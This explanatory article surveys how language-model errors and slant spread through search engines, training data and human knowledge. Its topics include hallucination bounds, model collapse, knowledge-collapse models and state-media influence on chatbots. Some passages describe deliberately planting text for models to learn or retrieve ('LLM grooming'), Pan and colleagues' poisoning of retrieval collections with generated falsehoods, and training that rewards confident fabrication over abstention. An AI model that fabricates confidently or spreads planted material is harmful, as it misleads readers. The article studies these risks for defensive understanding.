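# How misinformation and bias from language models spread through search and other information systems, and what follows

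## How text from language models enters search and other information systems

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which also enables it to write and answer questions. During the 2020s, language models have become part of the information systems in which people find or store knowledge, such as search engines, encyclopedias, news sites and scholarly indexes. Publishers use them to write web pages, and search companies use them to compose answers from web pages. A sentence written by one model can therefore become the source for another model's answer, and later part of the text used to train a third. If the sentence is false or leaves out something important, the later models can repeat the error or omission.

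Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, define misinformation as false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. As a practical test, Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, treats content as misinformation if it contradicts the best available evidence. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads on purpose. A language model can produce misinformation without anyone meaning to deceive.

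### How a model learns, and why it invents things

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they gather a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers until the probabilities it assigns to words match that text as closely as possible. In post-training, they adjust the resulting "base model" further, using sample answers and people's ratings of its output, so that it works as an assistant. The pretraining text isn't labeled as true or false, and it includes novels, jokes and honest mistakes.

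Removing false statements from the training text would not solve the problem, because a model trained only on true sentences can still produce false ones. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a model trained on two true sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may assign a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", which is plausible English but may be false.

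Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this intuition into a theorem. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood that a model produces.) They compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

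error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Ordinary pretraining pushes this gap towards zero. For birthdays, the middle term is also tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern connects a name to a date, so if a person is absent from the training text, judging whether a date is right is close to a coin toss. Doubling that error rate of about one half gives about one. The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it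 appears so often in the training text.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Human ratings can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can reward a convincing fabrication.

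Researchers disagree about why language models hallucinate and whether hallucination is inevitable. Shao ties it to next-word prediction and expects it to last as long as models work that way. Kalai and colleagues' bound, however, applies to any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues dispute that hallucination is inevitable, pointing out that a program which looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, and otherwise prints "I don't know", never hallucinates. But such a program is useless for most of what people ask. The practical issue is how often a model guesses and whether it flags the guess. There is some room for improvement here, because larger models have usable internal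 signals of their own uncertainty.

### How a page reaches a reader

Google's guide for website owners describes search in three stages. First, automated programs called crawlers follow links to new pages and download them. The search engine then analyses each page and may store it in an index, which is a very large database. When a user types a query, the engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them using hundreds of factors. Google drops many pages during this process. It groups pages with similar content and usually shows one from each group, and it may leave low-quality pages out of the index. As Google describes them, none of the three stages includes checking individual sentences against the facts, so the engine relies on relevance and general quality instead.

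AI search answers, such as Google's AI Overviews, add a step to ordinary search. They use retrieval-augmented generation, a method introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The system fetches documents that match the question and adds them to the model's instructions, and the model then writes an answer from them. In Google's version, the model also splits the question into several related searches. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might run separate searches on herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. The pages come from Google's ordinary index and ranking systems, and the answer links to some of them.

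Retrieval helps with facts that the model never learned, but much less with bad sources. In February 2025, as Shao recounts, an AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, and cited the story. A claim is "grounded" if the cited page supports it, so a grounded claim can still be false.

### One false sentence around the circuit

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. The following hypothetical example traces what could happen to the first of those dates.

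The true date is rare or missing in the training text, so the model supplies a wrong one. Post-training could have prevented this by making the model more likely to abstain, but it failed to. Somebody then asks the model for short biographies of computer scientists and puts them on a website. A careful editor would catch the wrong date, but a site that publishes ten thousand such biographies probably doesn't have one. Such a site is the first place where a single error can multiply.

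Google may decline to index the page, and its rules forbid mass-produced pages whose main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. But the page can still rank highly if hardly any reliable page addresses the question, a situation called a "data void". Some ranking systems also tend to place machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, which researchers call source bias.

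If the page ranks well and someone asks an AI search tool when Kalai was born, the tool may fetch the page and answer 3 July, with a link beside the date. The date then looks better supported than it did when the model first made it up. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, observe that users of a search engine who dislike one result can choose another, and that the engine learns from their choices. A single composed answer weakens this safeguard because it doesn't give users the same choice of results.

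Finally, crawlers collect pages again. Google tells website owners that its generative search models use crawlable pages both to learn patterns and to ground their answers, so one page can be used for both. The next training text may now include several pages with a date that no human source ever gave. The first model invented that date, and a second attempt produced a different one. A model trained on the later text could learn the date from its repetition across pages, and would be likely to give 3 July every time.

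Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, tested how readily false claims survive this kind of reuse by following twelve of them through five rounds of articles written by four models. In the last three rounds, each writer received six items with the false version, two with the correct one, some shared context, and two slots that held either the previous round's machine-written articles or more outside material. When the articles came back as input, the complete false claim appeared more often in the final round, by 7.29 percentage points, but open endorsement of it fell by 8.33 points. The articles had shifted towards reporting the claim as something that some people say, which sounds more responsible but still gives the next writer every detail. The effect is modest, and it comes from a simulation where false material outnumbered true by three to one. When Liu removed the false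 details from the returning articles, later articles mostly still repeated the error, presumably because the fresh material still contained it. In this simulation, recirculation therefore added to the existing supply of false material but did not sustain it by itself.

Filters affect which kinds of text survive when language models' output goes back into the written record. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates the effects of chance and filtering in a simplified mathematical model of this loop. In the model, if nobody filters the text, rare forms disappear first, by chance alone. Richer text can persist if publication and ranking reward quality or correctness, but filters that merely favour what is already common don't protect it. Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and then of quality, when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier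 ones. Retrieval collapse, a term from *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), means that machine-written pages first take over search results, and poor or malicious pages then get in. Unlike model collapse, retrieval collapse needs no retraining, so it could move as fast as people can publish.

### Three origins of false output, and the separate matter of slant

False output can start as an error in the source text, as an invention by the model, or as a deliberate plant.

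Errors in the source text include old misconceptions, propaganda and satire that lost its context. Models tend to reproduce them consistently, and post-training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Inventions often vary from one attempt to the next, as the birthdays in Kalai's example did, and tend to involve facts that few pages mention. Planting means publishing text so that models will learn or retrieve it, and doing this in bulk is called LLM grooming. Sadeddine and colleagues note that models may take in more of this material than people do, because models keep processing repetitive text that people would stop reading. One often can't tell from a single false answer whether the error was copied, invented or planted, but the remedies differ. Copied errors call for better source selection, inventions for better abstention, and planted text for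 something closer to security work.

An answer can consist entirely of true sentences and still be slanted, misleading readers through what it selects or omits. Weidinger and colleagues note that an accurate account of an event may be scarce in training text because people passed it on orally or wrote it in a less common language, or because a censor removed it. A model trained on the remaining text will favour the prominent version. It may also present a majority opinion as fact. Researchers use the term training-data bias for slant that comes from what a model's training text contains or lacks.

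Such bias is hard to see in any one answer. Sadeddine and colleagues cite press reporting that ChatGPT used words such as "expert" and "integrity" for men and was more likely to use "beauty" or "delight" for women. A fact-checker reading those texts one at a time might find nothing to correct, because the pattern appears only when many outputs are compared. Evidence about false statements and evidence about slant therefore usually come from different studies.

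### Harm to the reader and harm to the system

The direct harm is that a person believes something false and perhaps acts on it, for instance by ignoring a symptom that a doctor should see. Accuracy alone is a poor predictor of this harm. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it and stop checking.

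Second-order effects can occur even if no reader believes a falsehood. If every AI search answer were correct, readers would still have less reason to visit the sites that supplied the facts. Sadeddine and colleagues suggest that commercial sites could then lose advertising income, charities such as the Wikimedia Foundation could lose the visits that bring in donations, and some publishers could produce less or stop. The models would then have less good material to draw on. In the same survey, they suggest that the range of ideas may narrow, since several studies find that people who write with a model's help produce more similar texts than people who write without it. Trust could also suffer, and Weidinger and colleagues feared that misinformation at scale would weaken the shared stock of knowledge on which democratic decisions depend. These effects take longer to appear than wrong answers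 and are harder to attribute, and in 2021 they were largely forecasts.

### Early statements of the concern

That 2021 paper, most of whose authors worked at the AI company DeepMind, listed 21 risks from language models. It classed the spread of false information as an observed risk and cheaper disinformation as an anticipated one. It also noted that censorship of online encyclopedias could degrade a model trained on them, which is one part of the circuit described above.

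Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, tested how generated text affects question-answering systems that search a collection of documents. They used GPT-3.5, a now outdated model, to write one false document for each of about 3,000 questions, half answerable from Wikipedia and half from news about COVID-19. They then added these documents to the collections, where they made up at most 0.02% of the Wikipedia text and about 0.1% of the news. When the researchers told the model which falsehood to support, the systems' scores fell by between 14% and 87%, depending on the method. When they instead asked for a helpful background document and let the model make its own mistakes, the best system's score fell by 5% on the Wikipedia questions and 15% on the news questions.

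Those larger figures are close to a worst case, because every test question had a fake written specifically for it and the retrieval programs lacked the quality and spam controls of a commercial search engine. The smaller figures are arguably more worrying, because they came from a condition in which nobody was attacking the system.

Research since then has used several methods. Mathematicians model what happens, under stated assumptions, when training data fills up with machine-generated text. Experimenters alter training data, search rankings or what people read, which can isolate a cause, though in an artificial setting. Other researchers measure how much of the text on the web is machine-generated. Auditors question AI search tools and chatbots already in public use, and some look specifically for planted propaganda. They learn how often a product fails on the chosen questions, but little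 about who believed the answers. A few investigators have traced individual fabrications from first appearance to reuse, which proves that the whole process happens but not how often. Evidence on second-order effects comes mostly from field experiments, traffic records and surveys.

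## Mathematical models of training on machine-written text

Mathematical models of training on machine-written text reduce the process to a single loop, in which a language model learns from text and writes new text, and the next language model learns from that. Most of these mathematical models are crude, replacing all of human writing with a bell curve or a list of words. But their assumptions are explicit, so researchers can see which ones cause the damage and ask whether they hold in practice.

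### The simplest case

Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ². Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The "model" is a bell curve fitted to n samples by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the samples most probable. Its mean is the samples' average, and its variance is their average squared distance from that average.

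This variance comes out slightly too small. The samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, and the expected shortfall is a fraction 1/n. Now draw n new samples from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away, fit again and repeat. Each round shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after t rounds

expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

After 100 rounds (t = 100), about 37% of the original variance is left when n = 100, and 99% is left when n = 10,000.

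The standard correction for the shortfall is to divide by n − 1 instead of n. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still goes to zero. With the correction, the expected variance stays constant, but only because a few very wide runs keep the average from falling while the typical run narrows. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of rounds before the variance collapses grows roughly in proportion to n.

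The centre of the curve also moves. Without the correction, the expected squared distance between the fitted mean and the true mean equals the variance lost, which is 63% of σ² in the example with n = 100. After a long chain of models, the curve is therefore too narrow, and its centre has shifted away from the true mean in a random direction.

### Why rare facts and minority views go first

A list of separate items is a better model of text than a bell curve. Suppose a fact appears c times in a training text with a very large number of statements, and a model learns all the frequencies exactly, then writes a new text of the same length. The chance that the new text omits the fact is about e^(−c), which is 37% for a fact that appeared once and less than 1 in 20,000 for one that appeared ten times. Once a fact is missing, later models never see it, so they cannot recover it.

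Suresh and colleagues found that the time a word takes to disappear from a chain is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original text. By their formula, a word that occurred once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, a word that occurred ten times has about an 82% chance, and a word that occurred a hundred times is almost certain to survive. A bigger training text doesn't protect a rare fact unless it also contains more copies of that fact. Facts that appear once are also the ones that Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get wrong, even before the chain begins.

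When statements on a disputed question are copied repeatedly, one side eventually disappears. If 20% of the statements start on the minority side, that side has a 20% chance of being the one that survives, and its expected share stays at 20% throughout. Pure copying therefore doesn't favor the majority, but it does eliminate disagreement. The chance that two randomly chosen statements conflict is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n each round, just as the variance was.

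Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content "early" model collapse. In "late" collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. They also name two sources of error besides sampling. A model may be too simple for its data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two separate peaks, or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Either can make output degrade faster than the formulas above suggest.

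### The 2024 experiments

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop with a language model, and their paper in *Nature* made model collapse widely known. They took OPT-125m, a small and already old model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on these continuations. They repeated this for nine generations, in five separate runs.

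The models were scored by their perplexity on real Wikipedia text, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the increase was minor. In the best-known example, the prompt was about medieval church towers, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

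Later generations produced a narrower range of text, with more of what the first model would have rated as likely, but they also introduced errors that it would never have produced. Part of the narrowing may come from beam search, the method used to generate the text, which looks for probable wording and so favours common phrases over rare ones even before any retraining. The damage isn't always as obvious as the jackrabbits. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that retrained language models can stay fluent while their facts deteriorate, which is worse for readers because a wrong date is harder to spot than gibberish.

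### Adding new text to the old

In the main experiment and all the formulas so far, each generation's text replaces the previous text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if the text accumulates instead.

They answered first with linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model learns from T real examples with d input variables and noise of variance σ². Each later model learns from examples labelled by its predecessor, with fresh noise added. If the new examples replace the old, the error after t rounds is

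σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × t

If the new examples are added to the old ones, the last factor changes from t to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The terms shrink because the examples from round i make up only a fraction 1/i of the training set when they are added. Their noise shifts the fit by a correspondingly small amount, and squaring that shift gives 1/i².

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, where each model learns only from its predecessor's output but gets more of it every round. The error then grows logarithmically. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

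| Rounds | New text replaces old | Machine text only, growing in amount | New text joins old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | about 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | about 1.63 |

Much of the benefit thus comes from simply having more data, but only keeping the original text puts a ceiling on the error.

The experiments mostly agree. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the test provides little evidence about unusual human writing. The results were more troubling in a test with photographs of faces, where accumulation slowed the rise in error without stopping it. The generated faces still varied in major features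 such as gender but no longer had details such as glasses, which is the kind of early collapse that accumulation is supposed to prevent.

Critics have challenged the reply on two grounds. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Barzilai and Shamir showing that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that machine-made data can stop a model from improving even at 0.1% of the training set. This proof and the reply can both be correct. If a fixed share of the text comes from a flawed source, adding more text in the same proportions averages away the random noise but leaves the flaw. The error then stays bounded, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues say, but stops falling, as Dohmatob and colleagues say.

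Much of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

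### Mixing, filtering and checking

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a bound that requires developers to keep a non-negligible share of real data in the training data if repeated training on machine-written text is to remain stable. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a fixed minimum share is sufficient but not necessary. If developers keep old text in the training data, average error can remain bounded even as the human share shrinks towards zero, though some of the proofs require that the output of machine text doesn't grow too fast.

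Checking machine-written text before training on it can do more than limit the damage. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of machine-written data was much more useful than the whole unverified set, and in some settings more useful than the full human-written dataset. This is consistent with the mathematics of collapse because a checker adds information from outside the training loop. Running a program or checking a proof can show that an answer is wrong even if the model produced it with high confidence, but no comparable test exists for most biographies or accounts of a war.

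Checking statements for truth also doesn't improve coverage. A thousand correct statements about famous people will all pass, and statements about obscure people will still be missing. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* made a similar point about filters that favour common content. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that filtering can even speed up collapse. It considers organisations that each hold a small, partial dataset and keep only the machine-made samples that fit it. Diversity then falls towards zero at a power-law rate.

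Developers could instead try to identify machine-written text and leave it out. But as *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out, a journalist may ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write an article about them themselves. A detector would correctly label the article as human-written, even though its substance is the model's answer.

### Whether the loop amplifies a slant

Perfect copying leaves the expected share of each view unchanged, so a systematic drift requires a bias in the copying. One possible source is temperature, a setting in most models that makes likely words even likelier when it is lowered. In the simple case of a choice between two views, halving the temperature squares the odds.

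Suppose 40% of human-written statements take the minority side, and each new model learns only from its predecessor's output, written at a temperature of 0.5. The minority's share of the output falls to 31%, 16% and then 4% over the first three rounds. If half of each round's training text is instead fresh human writing, the minority's share of the training text falls from 40% and settles at 25%, while its share of the models' output settles at 10%. This toy calculation illustrates why the accumulation reply doesn't rule out slant, because human text can stop a distortion from growing without removing it. The temperature effect has some experimental support. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data each round, error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

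The direction of the tilt depends on its cause. Ratings that reward agreeable answers, or editors who publish only what will attract clicks, could favour a minority view as easily as a majority one. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites earlier work by Taori and Hashimoto on the general problem, in which reusing a model's outputs as training data amplifies distortions that the model introduced.

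### Which assumptions match current training

Total replacement doesn't match how models are trained in practice. Human text stays on the web after a model is trained, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already hold large collections of it. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for its third, and developers have become better at filtering them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore conclude that a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely. They still expect rare content to disappear, though they say it's unclear how much and how fast. Two of them also worked on the accumulation paper, and their account of training practice dates from March 2025, but the case against total replacement seems hard to dispute.

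In the list-of-items model, sampling error alone would cause total collapse after a number of rounds proportional to the size of the training text multiplied by a measure of its variety. At the scale of the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. This is reassuring about total collapse, but a fact with only one source can still vanish in the first round.

Pure accumulation isn't quite realistic either, because developers train on a selection of the accumulated text. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seems to level off when each model trains on a sample of that text, but in early 2025 nobody had proved it. Most studies also have each model learn from its own predecessor, whereas in practice models learn from one another's output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found little research on the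 long-term effects of this. Developers also now generate some training data deliberately, with tools such as Nvidia's *NeMo Data Designer* (2026).

The accumulation argument has a further gap, because its ceiling on error depends on an initial batch of human text. That batch exists for medieval churches. But for an event that happens next year, machine-written accounts may appear alongside or before the human ones, and no older archive can correct them. Keeping old training data also does not protect search results against retrieval collapse.

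### When people stop looking further

Unlike language models, people can choose where they get their information. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, modelled what happens when the more accessible source covers only the middle of a subject. He uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth seeking.

In his simulation, the truth is a bell-shaped distribution with somewhat fatter tails than a normal distribution. Each of 25 people repeatedly chooses between a full-price sample from the whole distribution, a discounted AI sample, and nothing. The AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, a range that holds a little over half of the distribution. Public knowledge is an estimate built from the latest hundred samples, and people earn more if their sample moves it closer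 to the truth. They learn from past rewards which kind of sample is worth buying. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and takes the existing public knowledge as the full range of what there is to know.

Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 with no discount, 0.22 when AI samples were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. The result depends heavily on two assumptions. If the AI leaves out only what lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, the effect is minimal. And without new generations, public knowledge loses some of its tails but doesn't keep getting worse. People who learn quickly that rare knowledge is valuable can also offset part of the discount's effect. The model is best read as a list of conditions for knowledge collapse. The least certain condition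 is that newcomers mistake what is easily available for all there is.

Rogers' paradox, a related puzzle from the study of cultural evolution, is that copying may not make a population better off on average, even though it is easier than learning for oneself, because copiers add nothing new and what they copy goes out of date. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy an AI system that tracked the population's average. The paradox persisted unless people whose copied answer failed then learned for themselves.

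Economic models also address who is made worse off. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model pairs of people working on a joint product. Each can do the work, leave it to AI at a lower cost, or do nothing. Their central assumption is that the quality of AI work falls as more people use it. They prove that if a task was worth doing without AI, and quality falls steeply enough that some people keep working by hand, everyone ends up worse off than before AI arrived. With the values they use for illustration, half the population switches to AI and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. People switch until AI is no better for them than doing the work themselves. By then, the drop in quality cancels out their savings and also lowers their partners' payoffs.

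In the same model, AI helps with tasks that nobody would have done otherwise, such as transcribing routine meetings. The theorem depends on the assumption that retraining degrades quality steeply, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results suggest that it needn't. The model also assumes that AI work is never better than human work, which is no longer true of many tasks.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, don't need the AI to get worse at all. In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, but they don't count that benefit to others when deciding how hard to work. AI gives accurate advice on the particular case, so people study less. General knowledge, meanwhile,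 goes out of date as the world changes. If X is its precision, then

1 ÷ X next period = 1 ÷ (X + what people's effort adds) + rate of change in the world

When the stock of general knowledge, X, is near zero, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to X². The effort people choose depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 4, effort shrinks faster than X², and a small stock of knowledge falls to zero. A society that starts with enough knowledge can avoid this collapse, but only if the AI's accuracy stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, general knowledge collapses from any starting point. If the elasticity is below 4, this collapse doesn't happen, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, and welfare is highest at an intermediate level of accuracy.

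*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the paper never measures this elasticity. A value above 4 would mean that a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by about a third or more, which seems a lot for doctors who must pass exams anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that professional standards can make effort less elastic. *Cognitive Commons* also questions the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. That assumption is hard to defend when AI already helps scientists design new proteins. In an extension where AI does create such knowledge but is an imperfect substitute for human effort, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the collapsed state retains some knowledge instead of none.

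The proposed remedy is to make AI advice deliberately less precise. The critique calls this politically and competitively infeasible. Customers would leave for a supplier that gave more precise answers. Better pooling of what people learn doesn't have this drawback, and in the model it always raises welfare.

However, the way beliefs are pooled matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting the training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of settings. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data do improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes it worse on at least one subject. Having a few general-purpose assistants answer everyone's questions looks worryingly similar to using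 the global system.

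## Experiments on slanted and false training data

Mathematical models can describe how a slant would grow once language models have it, but testing whether slanted text produces slanted answers requires changing what a model learns from and comparing the results. Ideally, researchers would train two large models from scratch on different text, but most cannot afford to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used six linked studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries. They argue that government control of the media already affects American chatbots' answers through the training text, without anyone at the companies intending it.

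### State-coordinated text in a Chinese corpus

The team first measured how much text of this kind a typical training corpus contains. They had two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: about 530,000 newspaper articles that appeared to follow scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared both collections with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from web crawls, which has about 190 million documents. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article in either collection. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

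The search found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. The researchers report that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia if Wikipedia pages are identified only by web address, and about 12 times if they are also identified by their text. Only about 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of this material. Some of the others were on the websites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer.

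The overall share of 1.64% is small, but the share within a topic matters more. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the match rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For soccer and the weather, it was close to the overall rate. If Chinese makes up 5% of a model's training text, state-coordinated documents are only 0.08% of the whole, but nearly one in four Chinese documents on the most heavily matched topic still contains state-coordinated wording. Adding a large collection of English novels would lower the first figure without changing the second.

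Uniform wording can increase the effect. Suppose 24% of the documents on a topic use the same official phrase at a certain point, while the other 76% are split evenly among 20 different phrases. A model that reproduces these frequencies exactly will write the official phrase 24% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds between any two phrases, it will do so about 67% of the time. Real documents don't overlap this neatly, but a minority of the text can dominate the answers if the wording of the rest varies enough.

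Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it publishes a lot, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training text and used mostly in one country. Censorship adds to that influence by removing competing accounts. State outlets often leave their articles free to read, while many independent publishers are making theirs harder to collect.

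### Testing commercial models for memorised phrases

The training text of commercial models is secret, so the team looked for traces of it in what the models write. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially characteristic of state-coordinated articles. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the model's continuation nearly matched the rest. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

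The models had probably seen the official wording in training, rather than guessing it because official language is formulaic. The comparison phrases, which included boilerplate such as copyright notices, were even more predictable. In CulturaX, 44% of their openings had only one recorded ending, against 6% for the state-coordinated phrases. The test doesn't show how much official wording the models saw, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise. It also doesn't show whether this text changed the models' answers about politics.

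### Adding state media to a model's training

Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text. They continued pretraining separate copies, each on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled papers, or general web pages from which they had removed documents resembling state-coordinated media. The two news sets matched in broad topic, year and length. They then gave every copy the same training in following instructions, mostly in English.

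The researchers asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a version without the extra Chinese text and judged which was more favourable to the government, so 50% would mean no change. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the version trained on it gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time. The other news and the web pages also raised this share, but by less. After 64,000 examples, the scripted-news version denied that China is an autocracy and described it as a "people's democracy". The original version and the one trained on web pages both called it an autocracy.

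The effect was weaker for questions in English, and much weaker for questions about other countries. It carried over best to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text. A slant learned in training seems to be tied partly to the tokens of the training text.

The researchers controlled the training text only in this step of the argument, so it is good evidence of cause and effect for this model. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to commercial models. Text that a model sees late in training tends to influence it more, and here the scripted news came after all the original pretraining. The 6,400 examples, at no more than 512 tokens each, also come to at most 3.3 million tokens, whereas even Meta's first Llama model learned from 1.4 trillion. The same articles scattered through a full training run would presumably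 have much less effect. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, and they found the same pattern when they repeated it with the newer Llama 3.1.

### The same question in two languages

If a slant stays partly within a language, commercial models that learned from Chinese state media should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The team first tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They then translated the answers so that judges saw each pair in one language and couldn't tell which answer was originally Chinese. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons about China, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

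In a larger test with language models as judges, the Chinese answer won 69% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. Using a sample of human judgements to correct for possible bias in the model judges barely changed the results.

The researchers had written these questions themselves, so they repeated the test with 952 real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Most came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They found the same pattern. In a small sample of WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half the users wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, such as a school essay or a text for work. Some of this writing could end up online and carry the slant back into training data.

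The questions in each pair differed only in language, so the language caused the difference in the answers. The claim that state media is the reason is still an inference from the earlier studies.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last of the six studies covered countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one government's media policy affects most of the text in that language. The team asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country, its institutions and its leaders. The less press freedom a country had on the Reporters Without Borders index, the more the answers in its national language favoured the country and its leaders, compared with answers in English. For the freest countries, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the national language.

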